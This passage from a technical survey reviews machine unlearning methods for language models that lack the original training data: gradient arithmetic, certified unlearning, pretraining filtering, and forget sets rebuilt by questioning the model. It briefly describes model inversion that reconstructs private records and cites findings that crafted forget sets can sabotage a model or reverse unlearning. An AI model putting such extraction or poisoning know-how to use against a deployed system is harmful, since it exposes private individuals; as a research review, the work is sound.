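The last column matters most for DFSU. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues themselves inserted 500 private records into the training data. To generate imitations, they reused the sentences from those records and replaced the private details with random ones. The published algorithm also lists a training corpus among its inputs, apparently to train the model that reconstructs text. The method never used the original private details, but it used the sentences around them, which a developer without the records wouldn't have. In a smaller test on an unmodified model, the sentences came from an outside data set, which is closer to what the label suggests.

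Geometric Unlearning has a different hidden input, the true answers used to choose its settings. Tan and colleagues recommend changing the last one or two layers and generating 20 to 30 prompts per name. They chose these settings by comparing extraction strength, which can't be measured without the true answers. A developer who has only a name can copy the settings but can't check whether they suit a new target.

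### Unlearning after the forget set is gone

RELOAD depends on simple arithmetic. The loss on the whole training set $D$ is the sum of the losses on its parts, and the same is true of the gradients:

$$\nabla L(D_{\text{forget}}) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D_{\text{retain}})$$

The developer saves $\nabla L(D)$ when training ends. If someone later asks for deletion, the developer can delete the person's records immediately, compute the gradient on the remaining data (the retain gradient) and subtract it from the saved gradient to get the gradient on the deleted records (the forget gradient). For example, if the saved gradient for one weight is 0.5 and the retain gradient is −1.5, the forget gradient is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.

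RELOAD uses a gradient that the developer saved, which is valid only at the weights where it was computed, so the method can take only one step of gradient ascent. It then resets the weights that seem most specific to the deleted data and fine-tunes the model on the retain set. On the 1% split of TOFU, RELOAD reached a forget quality of 0.40 and raised model utility by 0.07. NPO with a retain term reached a higher forget quality, 0.58, but lowered utility by 0.14. Both methods pass the usual threshold for forget quality, which is easy to reach on this split.

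The saved gradient has one number for every weight, and someone who downloads an open model won't have it. It could also leak information about the deleted records. Newatia and colleagues argue that existing methods of reconstructing data from gradients would work poorly on this one, but they don't prove that reconstruction is impossible.

### Why the corpus may be missing or unusable

Many companies publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret, so anyone else who wants to remove something from the model has to work without the data. Even the organisation that trained a model may have deleted old data to save space or to comply with a retention policy.

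A forget set of private records also creates a risk of its own. Newatia and colleagues divide the risk to a person at time $t$ into the risk from stored data, $R_D(t)$, and the risk from the trained model, $R_M(t)$. The total grows for as long as either remains:

$$\int_0^T \big(R_D(t) + R_M(t)\big)\,dt$$

Companies often collect deletion requests for months and process them together, and ordinary unlearning methods require them to keep the records until then. If the chance of a breach is 0.5% a month, waiting six months adds about a 3% chance of a breach. European law allows companies to keep the data temporarily for this purpose, so the added risk doesn't show that current practice is illegal, but it is a reason for better methods and stricter deadlines.

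Asking the person to supply a forget set causes other problems. Li and colleagues, who developed MAGE, point out that a company can't easily tell whether the person has a right to remove everything in it, so someone could submit another user's data. Earlier research they cite also found ways to design a forget set that makes the model perform badly when it later sees common, harmless words, or that lets an attacker reverse the unlearning. A name is much easier to check than a large collection of text, but it doesn't prove who sent the request, and several people may share it.

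Lawsuits can also require a company to destroy data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers the copyright owners of books on an agreed list of these downloads. A federal court approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), Anthropic agreed to destroy the original files and any copies made from them. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment or the end of any duty to preserve evidence for litigation.

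This case shows that a company can have a duty to destroy text that might otherwise serve as a forget set. It isn't an example of unlearning, because the destruction terms concern files rather than models. The National Law Review also reports Anthropic's statement that no commercially released model had these data sets in its training corpus. If a company had trained a model on such files, it could buy another copy of a published book to use as a forget set, but it couldn't replace a destroyed medical record that way.

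### Do most methods really need the original corpus?

Papers differ in what data they say existing unlearning methods need. Later in *Less is More*, Tan and colleagues narrow their broad claim about the original corpus, writing that existing methods assume access to a data set about the target and that many also need retain data. Zhou and colleagues write that gradient ascent and NPO need either the original corpus or an explicit forget set.

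The standard unlearning objective doesn't require its examples to come from the training data, and research on unlearning knowledge from pretraining already relies on substitutes. For example, WMDP's creators collected 24,453 documents as the forget set for its biology part. Li and colleagues describe a forget set for RWKU that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia pages. Neither set requires access to the training corpus of the model undergoing unlearning.

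Much of the evidence for strong methods comes from TOFU and MUSE, two benchmarks that supply the original training data. Having the exact wording makes a large difference on these benchmarks. When Tan and colleagues gave NPO their synthetic prompts instead of TOFU's original question-answer pairs, extraction strength on the one-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.627 rather than 0.099. NPO can run without the original data, but it removed much less in this test.

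Substitutes for the original data can also be expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP data sets and questions. That may be reasonable for a subject such as hazardous biology, but not for one person's deletion request.

### Removing influence and suppressing knowledge

A developer who has the corpus can aim to remove the influence of particular documents. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the corpus, $D_f$ the documents to remove and $U$ the unlearning method. The aim is

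$$U(A(D), D_f) \approx A(D \setminus D_f)$$

Without the original training data, nobody can produce the retrained reference model on the right-hand side, and often nobody knows which documents belong in $D_f$. The practical aim is then to suppress knowledge of a subject so that the model doesn't reveal it in response to any prompt.

Suppose Carmen Montenegro were a real novelist, and both a private interview and a newspaper profile mentioned the genre of the novels. A model retrained without the interview would still learn the genre from the profile. If the aim is to remove the interview's influence, the unlearned model should therefore still be able to name the genre, but if the aim is to suppress knowledge of Montenegro, it should not, even though nobody objected to the profile.

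Conversely, a model might stop giving any facts about Montenegro, yet someone could still tell from its token probabilities that the interview was in the training data. This would satisfy someone who wants the model to stop answering questions, but not someone who wants the trace of a document removed.

It can be hard to attribute knowledge to particular documents. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) compared song lyrics with large collections of training text. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, and about 20% of the song falls within seven-word sequences that also appear in an older collection. Removing every copy of the song from the training data would leave the poem, so a retrained model might still complete the quoted lines. Suppressing those lines would also affect the model's knowledge of the poem.

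Researchers also use the retrained reference to judge when to stop unlearning. Without its score for comparison, a low score could mean either that the method worked well or that it went too far. Forget quality and PrivLeak both depend on the reference. The PrivLeak values that Tan and colleagues report for Geometric Unlearning therefore required a model retrained on the original data without the forget set, even though the method doesn't use that data.

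### What certified source-free unlearning proves

Most claims about unlearning depend on tests. Basaran and colleagues instead prove that, under certain assumptions, their method produces almost the same result as retraining, even though the method has no access to the retained data.

They use a definition from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about one person's data. Let $P$ be the probability that the unlearned model falls in some set of possible models, and let $Q$ be the same probability for a model trained without the forget set and then put through the same procedure. For every such set, the method must satisfy

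$$P \le e^{\epsilon} Q + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad Q \le e^{\epsilon} P + \delta$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, hardly any test could distinguish the two distributions. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a result with a 10% probability under one distribution has a probability of at most about 16.5% plus $\delta$ under the other.

The method has three steps. The first estimates the curvature of the loss on the retained data, which determines how far the weights should move. This curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, $H$. With $n$ original examples, of which $m$ are to be removed, the estimate is

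$$\hat{H}_r = \frac{nH_s - mH_u}{n-m}$$

where $H_s$ comes from the surrogate data and $H_u$ from the forget set. The second step moves the trained weights $w^*$ to

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \frac{m}{n-m}\,\hat{H}_r^{-1}\,\nabla L(D_u, w^*)$$

where $D_u$ is the forget set and $L$ is the average loss. This is a step of gradient ascent, adjusted for curvature. With a single weight, 100 examples, 10 to remove, a curvature of 2 and a forget gradient of 0.9, the weight moves by $(10/90) \times 0.9/2 = 0.05$. No retain gradient is necessary because a fully trained model has a total gradient of zero, so the retained part must exactly cancel the forget part. RELOAD uses the same sum in the other direction.

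The third step adds random noise to hide the remaining difference from a retrained model. The theorem limits this difference to a distance $\Delta$. When the surrogate and original data sets are the same size,

$$\Delta = \frac{2\gamma L_0 m^2}{\alpha^3 n^2} + \|\nabla L(D_u, w^*)\|\,\frac{2mn\beta\,\text{TV}}{(n\alpha - m\beta)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, $L_0$ limits its slope and $\gamma$ limits how quickly its curvature changes. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the surrogate and original data have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. The first term is the error from taking a single step, which would exist even with the original data. The second is the error from using a surrogate. If the forget set is a tenth of the data and $\beta = 2\alpha$, the fraction in the second term is $0.625\,\text{TV}/\alpha$,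 so doubling TV doubles the error from the surrogate.

The noise has standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is about 9.7 times $\Delta$ for every weight. A poor surrogate doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it requires more noise, which can make the model less useful.

The main assumption is that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction like a bowl and has a single lowest point. This can hold for a simple linear classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights, but not for a language model, whose loss has many flat directions and low points. If $\alpha$ is zero, the formula gives no limit. The full Hessian of a model with seven billion weights would also have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

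The guarantee also requires the exact distance between the two data sets, which nobody can calculate without the original data. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the trained model and the surrogate, and acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee. They tuned the constants for the loss in each experiment instead of deriving them.

The main experiments on real data used image classifiers, with surrogate data sets made by splitting the same data set in two. In nine comparisons, accuracy on the forgotten images was within 2.5 percentage points of a retrained model's. This is encouraging but weak evidence of removal, because a retrained classifier still classifies most of the forgotten images correctly after training on similar ones. The theorem holds for simple models but provides no certificate for language models. It also requires the forget set, so it wouldn't help someone who has only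 the name of what the model should forget.

### What developers can do with the corpus

A developer with full access to the training data can remove text about a subject before the model learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

A language model first extracted key terms from the WMDP biology documents. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a smaller classifier, which decided whether to remove it. About 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer than two terms and skipped the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version didn't use the classifier and removed every document with at least two terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining data.

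Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no general loss of ability outside biology.

Even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the WMDP biology text, the filtered models had less of the hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but had no such effect on the filtered models.

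Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models could answer questions when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answers in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of methods withstood both further training and an abstract in the prompt. Filtering also requires training a new model, so it can't handle individual unlearning requests that arrive after training.

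O'Brien and colleagues published both the filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers can unlearn hazardous biology from the unfiltered model and compare the result with a model that was not trained on most of the relevant text. The filtered model comes close to the retrained reference that WMDP otherwise lacks, but it isn't an exact match, because the filter also removed harmless documents and probably missed some relevant ones.

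### Finding the forget set in the corpus

A developer who has the training corpus still has to find the right documents for each unlearning request. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents RASLIK, a method that starts from one unwanted output and compares its gradient with the gradient of each training example. The examples with the most similar gradient directions become the forget set, and those with the most opposite directions become the retain set. To reduce computation, RASLIK compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers.

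In their experiments, choosing the retain set this way balanced forgetting and retention better than keyword search, and even better than sampling from the correctly labelled examples. One reason may be that training on an example whose gradient is opposite to that of the unwanted output moves the weights in roughly the same direction as gradient ascent on that output, so both parts of the objective help with forgetting. But the method leaves out knowledge whose gradient is similar to that of the unwanted output, which is the knowledge at greatest risk of damage. The tests also used fine-tuning sets of 22,000 and 57,000 examples, far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

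Jha and colleagues call the task "forget set curation" and test it on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, has 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. In each request, a model must stop reproducing 50 of these works word for word but keep its knowledge about them. For example, it should stop reciting *Harry Potter* but still know that Harry sleeps in a cupboard under the stairs.

The relevant text is scattered across many documents. For Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", five-word sequences found in one training collection covered 94% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. The lyrics also appeared in unexpected places, such as a programming file, a news report about a flash mob and a sandwich review.

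The researchers counted a passage as reproducible if the model gave its exact continuation a probability of at least 0.001. They used keyword search to build forget sets from part of the OLMo models' pretraining data, then applied SimNPO. For the other four models, the same data stood in for their original pretraining data.

| Model | Fewer reproducible passages in requested works | Fewer reproducible passages in other works |
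|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | 43.1% | 30.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 51.2% |
| Nemotron-9B | 14.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.0% | 2.9% |

On average, the models lost slightly more of the works they should have kept than of those they should have forgotten. Access to the pretraining data didn't reliably help, since the two OLMo models had the best and worst results. Accuracy on factual questions about the works fell by only about one percentage point on average, so the damage was mainly to word-for-word recall.

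Jha and colleagues then skipped the search and gave the unlearning methods the exact passages that the evaluation would test. This almost eliminated the requested text, but it also suppressed much of the other works and reduced general ability in some models. Some of the damage therefore comes from the unlearning methods themselves, which affect other knowledge even when the forget set contains exactly the right text.

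## Can a forget set be rebuilt from the model itself?

Someone who asks a company to remove their data from a model can list facts about themselves, but can't see which of those facts the model has learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, call this mismatch "forget-set misalignment". Learned facts missing from the list stay in the model, and trying to remove facts the model never learned mainly harms other knowledge. Instead of using the requester's list, several recent methods prompt the model about the target and build a surrogate forget set from its answers.

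### Requests that don't match what the model knows

Kim and colleagues picked 20 authors from TOFU and 15 questions about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten of the 15 answers for each author, along with all the data about the other 180 authors. For each of the 20 authors, their simulated deletion request covered five of the ten answers used in training and the five left out. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent without a retain set, once on only the requested answers that had been used in training and once on all the requested answers. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer.

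| Facts | Before | After unlearning known facts only | After unlearning known and unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Forgetting five facts about an author did not spread to the other five. The probability of those other facts fell to 0.624, only slightly below the 0.658 for facts about authors outside the request, so nearly all of the drop was general damage to the model. If a request about Carmen Montenegro included the birthplace but not the genre, the model would forget the genre only slightly faster than facts about other novelists.

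Adding the unknown facts lowered the probability of the known, requested facts by only another 0.02, but lowered the probability of facts about the other authors by 0.25. Both runs removed about the same amount of target knowledge, so more thorough forgetting can't explain the extra damage. The model's replies about the other authors showed less damage, with a ROUGE of 0.64 after the first run and 0.61 after the second. Much of the loss was therefore in the model's confidence in answers it could still partly give.

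By the inner-product rule, a forgetting step harms other knowledge when the two gradients overlap. Kim and colleagues found much more gradient overlap with the retained data for the unknown facts than for the known ones. This may be because gradient ascent pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. The tokens of a memorised answer start with probabilities near 1 and get almost no push at first, while the unlikely tokens of an unknown answer get nearly the full push immediately. SimNPO pushes less on answers that are already unlikely, so it might do less of this damage, but Kim and colleagues used only gradient ascent in this experiment.

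### Asking the model for a list of facts

CONFS first gives the model a name and asks five times for everything it remembers about that person. GPT-4o splits the replies into single facts, such as "Montenegro, genre, historical fiction". CONFS asks follow-up questions about some facts. If the model names a book, for example, CONFS asks when the book came out and accepts "UNKNOWN" as an answer. GPT-4o then writes one or two questions with short answers for each fact.

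The last step removes answers that the model doesn't give consistently. CONFS asks the model each question five more times, and a smaller language model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the original one. If the average is 0.7 or more, CONFS drops the question. It keeps false claims that the model repeats consistently, since users would see those too. The whole process takes about four minutes per author on one H200 graphics processor.

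Kim and colleagues compared the results with the 400 true question-answer pairs for the 20 authors in TOFU's 10% split. They also tried a plain request for question-answer pairs and the prompts that RWKU's creators used to generate text about famous people. The last column shows how much the loss on other authors rose from its value of 0.45 before unlearning.

| Source of the forget set | Questions | True facts found | Questions that match a true fact | Rise in loss on other authors |
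|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 392 | 18% | 9% | 3.53 |
| RWKU-style prompts | 4,000 | 16% | 26% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 300 | 38% | 43% | 0.11 |

The 38% figure understates what CONFS found, because a true answer counted as found only if a single generated question matched all of it. For instance, the answer that Rajeev Majumdar was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh, counted as missed even though CONFS generated one question with the answer "Dhaka" and another with the answer "Bangladesh". More than half of the missed answers had at least one part in the generated set, so CONFS found nothing for fewer than a third of the 400 answers.

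The unlearning results also indicate that the CONFS questions must have affected more of the facts than the strict count includes. After gradient ascent with these questions, the average probability of the true answers was 0.372 for facts about the target authors and 0.621 for facts about other authors. If the 62% of facts that CONFS "missed" had fallen only as far as the facts about other authors, they alone would have contributed 0.62 × 0.621, or 0.385, to the target authors' average, which is more than the actual average of 0.372.

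With gradient ascent, CONFS separated the target from other knowledge better than the true pairs did. The true pairs lowered the probability to 0.303 for the target authors and 0.331 for the others, so they were barely selective. One likely reason is that the true answers are full sentences, so gradient ascent also lowers the probability of their ordinary words, while a CONFS answer may be just "Dhaka". With a retain loss, the true pairs gave a wider gap, 0.448 and 0.843 compared with 0.521 and 0.781 for CONFS, although CONFS still kept a higher ROUGE on the other authors. Refusal tuning without a retain set made the models refuse almost everything with either forget set, so ROUGE on questions about other authors fell to about 0.02.

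CONFS had less effect on knowledge from pretraining. For the first ten famous people in RWKU, gradient ascent reduced ROUGE on direct questions from 0.521 to 0.060 with CONFS and to 0.065 with text generated in the benchmark's own style. Only refusal tuning showed a large difference between the two. Its ROUGE fell to 0.368 with CONFS but was 0.525 with the benchmark-style text.

### How MAGE maps what the model associates with a name

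MAGE also starts from an anchor, but it follows the model's associations outward from the name:

1. It asks the model ten times for five to ten short statements about the target. A separate tool extracts the names, dates, works and events from each reply.
2. It scores each item $v$ by the share of replies that mention it, $s(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{v \in \text{reply } i\}$ with $N = 10$. If six replies about Montenegro mention historical fiction and one mentions romance, the scores are 0.6 and 0.1. MAGE keeps items that score at least 0.3 on TOFU or 0.2 for famous people.
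3. It asks how each of these items relates to the target, and extracts and scores the new items in the same way. It repeats this for up to two or three links from the name. The result is a "memory graph", in which the weight $w(u,v)$ of a link from $u$ to $v$ is the share of all mentions in the replies about $u$ that are mentions of $v$.
4. It takes random walks through the graph from the target, choosing the next item with a probability proportional to $w(u,v)/(1+\text{visits to } v)$. Strong associations therefore come up more often, but one earlier visit halves an item's chances relative to the others.
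5. For each pair of neighbouring items on a walk, the model writes a one-sentence statement and turns it into a forget question. Walks that avoid the target produce neighbour questions for the retain side of the training.

One forget question for Taylor Swift is "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" A neighbour question asks which British artist included "New York" as a hidden track (Ed Sheeran). The forget loss applies only to the answer, which in the Swift example is the target's name. However, the published prompt requires the question to contain the name, which this example does not do. Making the model less likely to say "Taylor Swift" after a song title may not stop it from naming the song when a user asks about her.

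Li and colleagues, who developed MAGE, compared it on the 1% split of TOFU with the true question-answer pairs and with simply asking the model to write and check its own questions. These are their results for NPO with Llama-2-7B:

| Source of the forget set | Answer probability | ROUGE on target | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.001 | 0.628 |
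| True pairs | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| MAGE | 0.073 | 0.249 | 0.097 | 0.395 |
| Direct questioning | 0.439 | 0.493 | 0.054 | 0.574 |

MAGE came much closer than direct questioning to the forgetting that the true pairs achieved. But utility fell in the same order as answer probability, so stronger forgetting still came with more loss of other knowledge, wherever the questions came from. The table can't show which forget set is most selective, because each run stopped at a different level of forgetting. The average also partly hides the damage MAGE did to a combined score for questions about real authors, which fell from 0.167 to 0.038 with MAGE but rose to 0.240 with the true pairs.

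When a retain term kept predictions close to the original model's, MAGE lowered answer probability to 0.158 with a utility of 0.536, while the true pairs lowered it only to 0.471 with a utility of 0.594. On a one-billion-weight Llama model, NPO with MAGE reduced answer probability from 0.774 to 0.449 but ROUGE only from 0.647 to 0.632, so the model still gave most of its old answers.

For eight famous people, Li and colleagues also compared MAGE with ELUDe, a set of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia pages. NPO with MAGE lowered ROUGE on the target from 0.678 to 0.330 and on neighbour knowledge from 0.690 to 0.404, a loss of 0.82 points of neighbour knowledge for every point of target knowledge. The ratio for ELUDe was 0.76. With gradient ascent, the ratios were 0.36 for MAGE and 0.33 for ELUDe. Questions generated from the model's own answers were therefore about as selective as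 questions based on an outside source, but NPO was imprecise with both.

### Do the facts have to be true?

A model asked about a person will invent some of its answers. To test whether this makes the forget set less effective, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 label each of MAGE's questions about famous people as correct or incorrect. They then ran gradient ascent on mixtures ranging from entirely incorrect to entirely correct, and the results hardly changed.

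This may not contradict the finding that unknown facts do extra damage, because a model gives a low probability to a fact it never learned and probably a much higher one to a falsehood it produced itself. CONFS uses the same distinction when it keeps false claims that the model repeats.

Another, less favourable explanation is that the method mostly weakens the target's name instead of removing particular facts. If every answer in the forget set is that name, any question that calls for it, even an inaccurate one, could suppress it. A forget set of questions about invented songs, which the model had never associated with Taylor Swift, would help distinguish the two explanations.

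The choice of neighbour questions made a small difference. When Li and colleagues replaced them with general Wikipedia data, ROUGE on neighbour knowledge fell by 1.9 points in one experiment and 1.3 in another, while forgetting improved slightly. Coverage of the memory graph mattered more, since forget sets that covered less of it weakened forgetting and left neighbour knowledge about the same.

### Recovering the pattern of private records

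A name doesn't help if the target is a type of detail, such as IP addresses scattered through thousands of records. Zhou and colleagues' method, DFSU, tries to recover such records by model inversion, an attack that reconstructs text from a model's outputs. A model's probabilities for the next token carry some information about the preceding text because they depend on all of it. Zhou and colleagues train a second model to guess that text from the probabilities at a single position.

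They then give the target model the sentences from the original records with random private details filled in. The second model converts the target model's probabilities into imitation records, and a language model marks the private details in them. The unlearning loss treats the two kinds of token differently:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{context}} - \beta\,L_{\text{private}}$$

Both terms are ordinary training losses, the first averaged over the unmarked tokens and the second over the marked tokens. For example, if the text is "My IP address is" followed by a number, training makes the number less likely and keeps the words before it likely.

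Zhou and colleagues ran their main tests on three small, open Pythia models. They inserted 500 private records into the training text and repeated each one between 10 and 100 times. They compared DFSU with an "oracle" that applied the same loss to the real records. The table gives results for models trained on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower values are better.

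| Model | Private details reproduced: before | Oracle | DFSU | Perplexity: before | Oracle | DFSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 4.64% | 0.69% | 0.75% | 13.71 | 14.11 | 14.09 |
| Pythia-410M | 28.78% | 0.06% | 0.13% | 8.39 | 8.69 | 8.83 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24.76% | 0.63% | 1.00% | 7.02 | 7.13 | 7.23 |

DFSU did almost as well as the oracle. In a second experiment, with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the 1.4B model's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.2% with the oracle and to 77.1% with DFSU. Marking the private tokens was essential. When Zhou and colleagues instead applied gradient ascent to whole records and pushed the 410M model to a similar level of removal, its perplexity rose above 40,000.

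The comparison doesn't show how much inversion contributes, because DFSU reuses the sentences of the original records. A simpler method would put random details into those sentences and unlearn them directly. Zhou and colleagues' main comparisons don't include this method, so the reused sentences might account for most of the forgetting. The reused sentences could also explain why forgetting spread from imitation records to real ones, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiment it didn't spread between facts about the same author. The tests gave the model the opening of a record and checked how it continued, so the model could still produce the details in response to other wordings.

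Zhou and colleagues also applied DFSU to an unmodified Pythia-1.4B, although nobody has catalogued the private information in that model. When a prompt ended with "176" as the first part of an IP address, the original model continued with ".55.55.55" and the unlearned one with ".239.94.106". Nobody knows whether either address belonged to a real person.

### Forget sets for whole subjects and skills

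For a subject such as biosecurity, the forget set can come from a model other than the target, since other models also contain knowledge of the subject. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, start from the subject's name and have GPT-4o-mini write a textbook. GPT-4o-mini first lists ten subfields, then 20 topics for each subfield at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800 topics. It then writes five chapters per topic, and the 20,000 longest sentences become the forget set.

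They tested three unlearning methods on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. On a score that combines forgetting with general ability, the expert-collected WMDP documents scored higher than the textbook in five of six biology comparisons and four of six cybersecurity comparisons, though several of the cybersecurity differences were under one point. With RMU on Mistral, either biology set lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 67.5% to 30.9%. On Llama, the expert set lowered it from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the textbook lowered it only to 49.2%.

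For Harry Potter, the textbook scored higher than excerpts from the novels in all six comparisons. In two, the published component scores are identical for both sets, which must be an error. The test used multiple-choice questions about the story, and a textbook states such facts more directly than the novels do. A publisher who wants a model to stop reciting the novels would need a different test.

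Each stage of writing improves variety slightly, which seems to help in some subjects. When Zhu and colleagues removed the topic lists, the combined score fell from 17.8 to 13.5 in biology but didn't change in cybersecurity.

An outside author may write about things the target model doesn't know and leave out things it does. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, therefore have the target model write its own forget set. Their method, BiForget, prompts the model about a list of concepts in the subject, then adds adversarial prompts and answers that the model seems to have memorised. They compared several forget sets using RMU on Llama-3-8B:

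| Forget set | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.1% | 47.2% | 63.8% |
| Expert-collected documents | 28.4% | 26.3% | 59.1% |
| Textbook by GPT-4o-mini | 33.0% | 27.2% | 45.0% |
| BiForget, by the target model | 26.5% | 28.6% | 62.7% |

In biology, unlearning with the model's own text removed slightly more knowledge than unlearning with the expert documents and reduced general ability less, while using well under half as much text. It did worse in cybersecurity, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker knowledge of that subject. The textbook's results differ a good deal from those of Zhu and colleagues, who measured 49.2% on hazardous biology and 59.7% on MMLU with the same unlearning method and model. Settings can therefore matter as much as the source of the text.

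Two other studies support the use of the model's own text. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports stronger forgetting with text sampled from the model than with text from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large public collection. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison, at similar levels of forgetting. It targets behaviours such as writing toxic text, recognising people's names in a passage and writing code. A search program tries many prompts and favours those whose output is relevant to the target and varied. For toxicity, the best prompts were quite ordinary, such as an instruction to write something "toxic and insulting".

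One method trains a small adapter on the model's own output and subtracts it from the model's weights. Subtracting an adapter trained on the model's own text raised perplexity from 7.2 to 7.8, while subtracting one trained on an existing set of toxic text raised it to 10.4, for nearly the same reduction in toxicity. When the method was used to remove the model's ability to recognise people's names, its average score for recognising other things was 0.28 with its own output and 0.23 with outside data.

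Xie and colleagues' full method alternates between subtracting a forget adapter and adding one trained on retain data. It reduced the share of programming problems the model solved from 69% to 0.3%, but accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 74% to 65%. The method still requires retain data, a way to score relevance and, for toxicity and code, prompts from public data sets.

### What questions fail to bring out

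A fact that doesn't appear in the model's answers during questioning can't enter the forget set, and Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that the fact will then remain in the model after unlearning. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, a fictional author in TOFU, MAGE found the birth year, the genre, the Prix Goncourt and several books, but not that the parents were a florist and a game developer. Direct questioning found both parents' jobs but missed the prize and all the books.

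A rebuilt forget set is most likely to miss facts that the model rarely states. Suppose the model mentions someone's home address in 5% of its replies. MAGE keeps an item about a famous person only if at least two of ten replies mention it, so it would discard the address about 91% of the time. An attacker who asked 100 times would have an over 99% chance of seeing the address at least once. A lower threshold would keep more of these facts, but also more claims that the model made up.

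Safety training could make the problem worse. A model that has learned to refuse questions about private individuals may reveal nothing to MAGE or CONFS, even though an adversarial prompt could still draw the facts out. BiForget's adversarial prompts partly address this. In a test on the Harry Potter books, PrivLeak, which is ideally zero, was −15.1 with the full method and −22.7 without these prompts. But the test used gradient ascent, which had reduced the model's utility to zero, so the result is weak evidence about usable models.

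The operator may not notice which facts are missing from the forget set, because MAGE measures coverage against its own memory graph, which contains only what the model has already output. If the operator tests the unlearned model with questions from the same graph, the unlearning can look complete while other facts remain in the model. Finding those facts requires true answers from another source. TOFU provides them, but a deletion request that gives only a name does not.

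Reusing one model's forget set for another model is also risky. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B often gave Taylor Swift's full name, Taylor Alison Swift, while Llama-2-7B did not.

### The privacy cost of writing the facts down

These methods compile private facts about a named person, along with some false claims, into a list that may not have existed before. For one TOFU author, the CONFS questions cover sexual orientation, full date of birth and the father's profession. Kim and colleagues correctly point out that their method reveals only content the model has already memorised. But without the list, an attacker would have to find the right questions, so the list makes the answers much easier to steal.

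CONFS also sends the facts to GPT-4o, which runs on another company's servers. An operator can avoid this by using small open models instead. When Kim and colleagues did so, a score that combines the two accuracy percentages for the forget set fell only from 0.40 to 0.38 or 0.37.

A generated list could still be safer than keeping the original records as a forget set. The operator could create the list, use it for about ten minutes of unlearning, then delete it. But it would be harder to check later whether the model had forgotten a private fact, because testing for one usually requires having the answer.

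The person concerned is well placed to spot errors and omissions in the list. But the operator would have to verify the requester's identity before showing them anything. Otherwise, anyone could obtain a person's private facts by asking for them to be deleted.

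## Can other knowledge be preserved without a retain set?

A forget set contains plenty of text that the model should keep handling as before, such as the phrase "writes in the genre of" in the answer about Carmen Montenegro. The original model's predictions for those words show its normal behaviour. Some methods therefore run a frozen copy of the original model on the forget set, instead of on separate retain examples, and use its predictions as the reference for what to preserve.

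This is a form of distillation, but the model and its copy start with identical weights, so training the model to match the copy's predictions would change nothing. The methods therefore edit those predictions, making the memorised token less likely and keeping the other tokens' probabilities in their original proportions. The edited probabilities stay fixed during training, so the model can stop changing once it matches them, whereas gradient ascent has no such end point.

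### Lowering the memorised token at every position

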